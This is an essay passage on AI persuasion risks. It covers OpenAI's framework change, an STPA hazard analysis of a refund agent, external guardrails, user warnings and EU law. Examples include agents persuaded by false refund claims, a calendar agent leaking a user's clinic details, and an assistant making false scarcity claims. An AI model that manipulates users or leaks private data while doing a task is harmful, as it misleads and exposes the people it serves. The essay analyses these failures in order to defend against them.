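OpenAI went in the opposite direction from Google in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the framework, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

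The announcement doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. It is probably the last one, since influence usually takes time and most of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months. Google gives a similar reason for not recommending stricter security at its manipulation threshold. It argues that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. This is a good objection, because slow harm is easy to overlook unless someone measures it regularly. OpenAI could leave persuasion off the list of risks that can block a release and still publish measurements of it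 for each new model. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so its position may change.

### A hazard analysis of a refund agent

Trials and thresholds measure harms that someone has already thought of. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find other harms before an accident, by asking how parts that each work could still cause harm together. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide for engineers, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA's four steps to AI. A simple example for illustrating these steps is a shop's customer-service agent that can issue refunds.

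Analysts begin by listing losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One possible loss is that the shop pays money it doesn't owe, and another is that a customer doesn't get money they are owed. One hazard is that the system accepts a claim for an order that doesn't qualify. The analysts also draw a boundary around what the shop controls, which includes the agent, the payment system and the staff, but not the customers or the courier.

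They then draw a diagram of who controls what. A manager sets the agent's refund limits, the agent instructs the payment system, and the payment system moves the money. Information flows back through payment confirmations, courier tracking, warehouse scans and customers' messages. The diagram may immediately reveal that the manager sees only customer satisfaction scores, which would make an agent that pays every false claim look excellent.

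In the third step, the analysts take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe.

| How the instruction goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It refunds a customer who received the goods and has no valid complaint |
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | It refuses a customer whose parcel really was lost |
| The timing is wrong | It pays before the warehouse has checked the returned item |
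| It goes on too long or stops too soon | It keeps paying monthly credits after staff have fixed the fault |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration sets off the touchdown signal, so the computer falsely registers a touchdown and switches off the thrusters in mid-air. The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake if a customer says a parcel never arrived while the courier's tracking is down, and the agent treats the customer's word as fact.

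The analysts turn each such scenario into a safety requirement. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing these requirements with software outside the agent, so that nobody can get around them by persuading the agent. They sort actions into those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows and those a person must confirm. The shop could block refunds to any bank account except the one used to pay, require a check of the order record before any refund, allow small refunds when a warehouse scan confirms the return, and have a person confirm the rest.

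That last rule may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 claims a day for £50 each, and 20 of them are false. If false claims persuade the agent 40% of the time, the shop loses £400 a day. The confirmation rule sends 18 of the false claims and 49 honest ones to an employee. At three minutes each, checking them takes about three hours and 20 minutes. If the employee rejects all 18 false claims, the daily loss falls to £40. But if the employee reads only the customers' stories and also believes the false ones 40% of the time, the loss is still £400. The employee needs independent evidence, such as the courier's records, as well as the authority to reject claims.

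Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps carry over to AI, although analysts have to allow for the systems' opaque workings and uncertain abilities. Doshi and colleagues studied a calendar agent that moved a work meeting to make room for a user's clinic appointment. When it told a colleague about the change, it could reveal that the appointment was for a sexually transmitted disease. They built a mathematical model of such an agent. A program that searched the model's possible sequences of actions, up to a set length, quickly found such leaks, but it found none once they added the rules.

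These demonstrations don't show that STPA prevents more harm than simpler methods would. A fairer test would have some teams use STPA and others spend the same amount of time on brainstorming and ordinary testing. After a year of use, researchers would count the serious problems each group had missed. If the STPA teams had missed as many as the others, the method would not be worth the effort.

STPA's usefulness for general-purpose models is also doubtful. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a system that can do almost anything. Engineers who use AI to help with the analysis also have to consider the hazards of the AI tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and identified hazards such as the tool emailing a report that still contained unresolved errors.

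### Defences outside the model

Rules imposed on an AI agent can limit what it does after it has been persuaded, but they do little to protect a person talking to a persuasive agent. Other defences try to detect the persuader or prepare the target to resist persuasion.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* lists account moderation and user verification among the safeguards that Google might use against misuse. A company can't tell from the number of accounts it bans how many it missed. To estimate this, it could have testers open realistic fraud accounts, then record how many its investigators catch and how quickly. If most of these accounts lasted long enough to complete a fraud, the company would have little reason to rely on this defence.

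The evidence about warnings is better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

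In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this didn't help them noticeably more than the general warning. Reminding people that the model could have an agenda may be enough. Labelling messages as AI-generated probably isn't, since *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) cites a 2025 paper reporting that such labels don't make messages less persuasive.

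The main doubt is whether warned people become more discerning or just more stubborn. The warning had no significant effect on their overall trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring. But every participant talked to a model trying to persuade them, so the experiments don't show how a warning affects someone who is getting honest advice. If, for example, a warning halved the effect of slanted arguments from 8 points to 4 and the effect of accurate corrections from 12 points to 6, people would be harder to mislead but also harder to inform. The gap between the two effects would shrink from 4 points to 2, and this result would count heavily against warnings.

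Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions straight after the conversation. A warning that people see every day may stop working, much as the testers of Claude Code became less likely to reject a dangerous command after approving many safe ones.

Training people to resist manipulation might have longer-lasting effects. Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, holds that exposure to weakened versions of an argument helps people resist the full version later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying the theory to AI. It describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating, to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The experiment didn't test chatbots, which can adapt their arguments to each person. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) is closer to that situation because it has students practise on simulated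 scams that respond to what they write. Some students reported a deeper understanding of how scams work, but they might still send money to a real scammer.

Verification procedures can work even when nobody spots the lie. A company might tell its staff to phone a known number before acting on any request to change a supplier's bank details. Suppose 1,000 employees receive a convincing fake request and 50 of them would normally act on it. A warning that halved this number would leave 25 victims, while a phone rule that staff followed 90% of the time would leave five. However, the estimate of five assumes that the message doesn't persuade people to skip the call, and real scammers often claim there's no time to check. If the employees most likely to believe the message were also the most likely to skip the call, the rule would protect far fewer than 45 of the 50.

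### What the law can measure

Companies choose most of these measures for themselves. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability or social situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

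The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it must assess four large-scale risks: harmful manipulation, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. OpenAI signed, so it must still assess manipulation even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

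Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the ban and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. This makes the rules hard to apply before a model's release, because researchers can't deliberately cause significant harm to test whether the model would cause it. The team therefore also measured manipulative cues, which testers can observe in advance, though a regulator couldn't rely on cue counts alone.

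After an AI system is released, regulators could learn more about how it influences users. Suppose a shopping assistant tells users that an item is about to sell out when it isn't. A regulator could ask the company to remove the claim for a random half of users and then compare purchases, returns and complaints. If 6% of users bought the item with the claim and 4% without it, the claim caused 200 extra purchases for every 10,000 users who saw it. If returns and complaints were also much higher with the claim, that would be good evidence that many of those buyers regretted their purchase.

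It would still be unclear whether the harm was "significant". If half of five million users saw the claim, they would make 50,000 extra purchases worth €4 million, but no buyer would have spent more than €80 because of it. The Act also covers significant harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the total is what matters, but the Act doesn't specify how large that total must be. If regulators couldn't reach a decision even with data like these, that would be a strong reason to ban specific techniques, such as false claims of scarcity, without requiring proof of significant harm.

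### Slow trials and narrow samples

All of this takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in Anthropic's test of whether people could work out how to reconstruct a virus, the uplift ratio was 1.97 for that model and 1.82 for Claude Opus 4. A regulator who waited for the laboratory trial's results would have learned about models that many users had already replaced.

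The trial also took a lot of time. Each of the 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of almost 24,000 hours. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would have needed up to 137,000 hours, and no company could run such a trial for every release.

Vaccaro and colleagues would use human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit. The predictions would need much better data than researchers have now. Of the nine earlier evaluations their paper lists, four don't give a sample size and only one has public data. Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to register trials securely in advance. They also want funders to offer quick grants for urgent studies and to pay for research that follows the same users across several generations of models.

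Results may also fail to carry over from one group of people to another. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in Britain, the United States and India. People in India responded significantly differently from people in one of the other two countries in 22 of 24 tests, while Britain and the United States differed significantly in only five of 14. The researchers recruited participants through online work platforms, and these people may not be typical of any of the three countries. Still, a company that tested a model only on British volunteers would have some basis for predicting its effect on Americans, but very little for predicting its effect on people in India.
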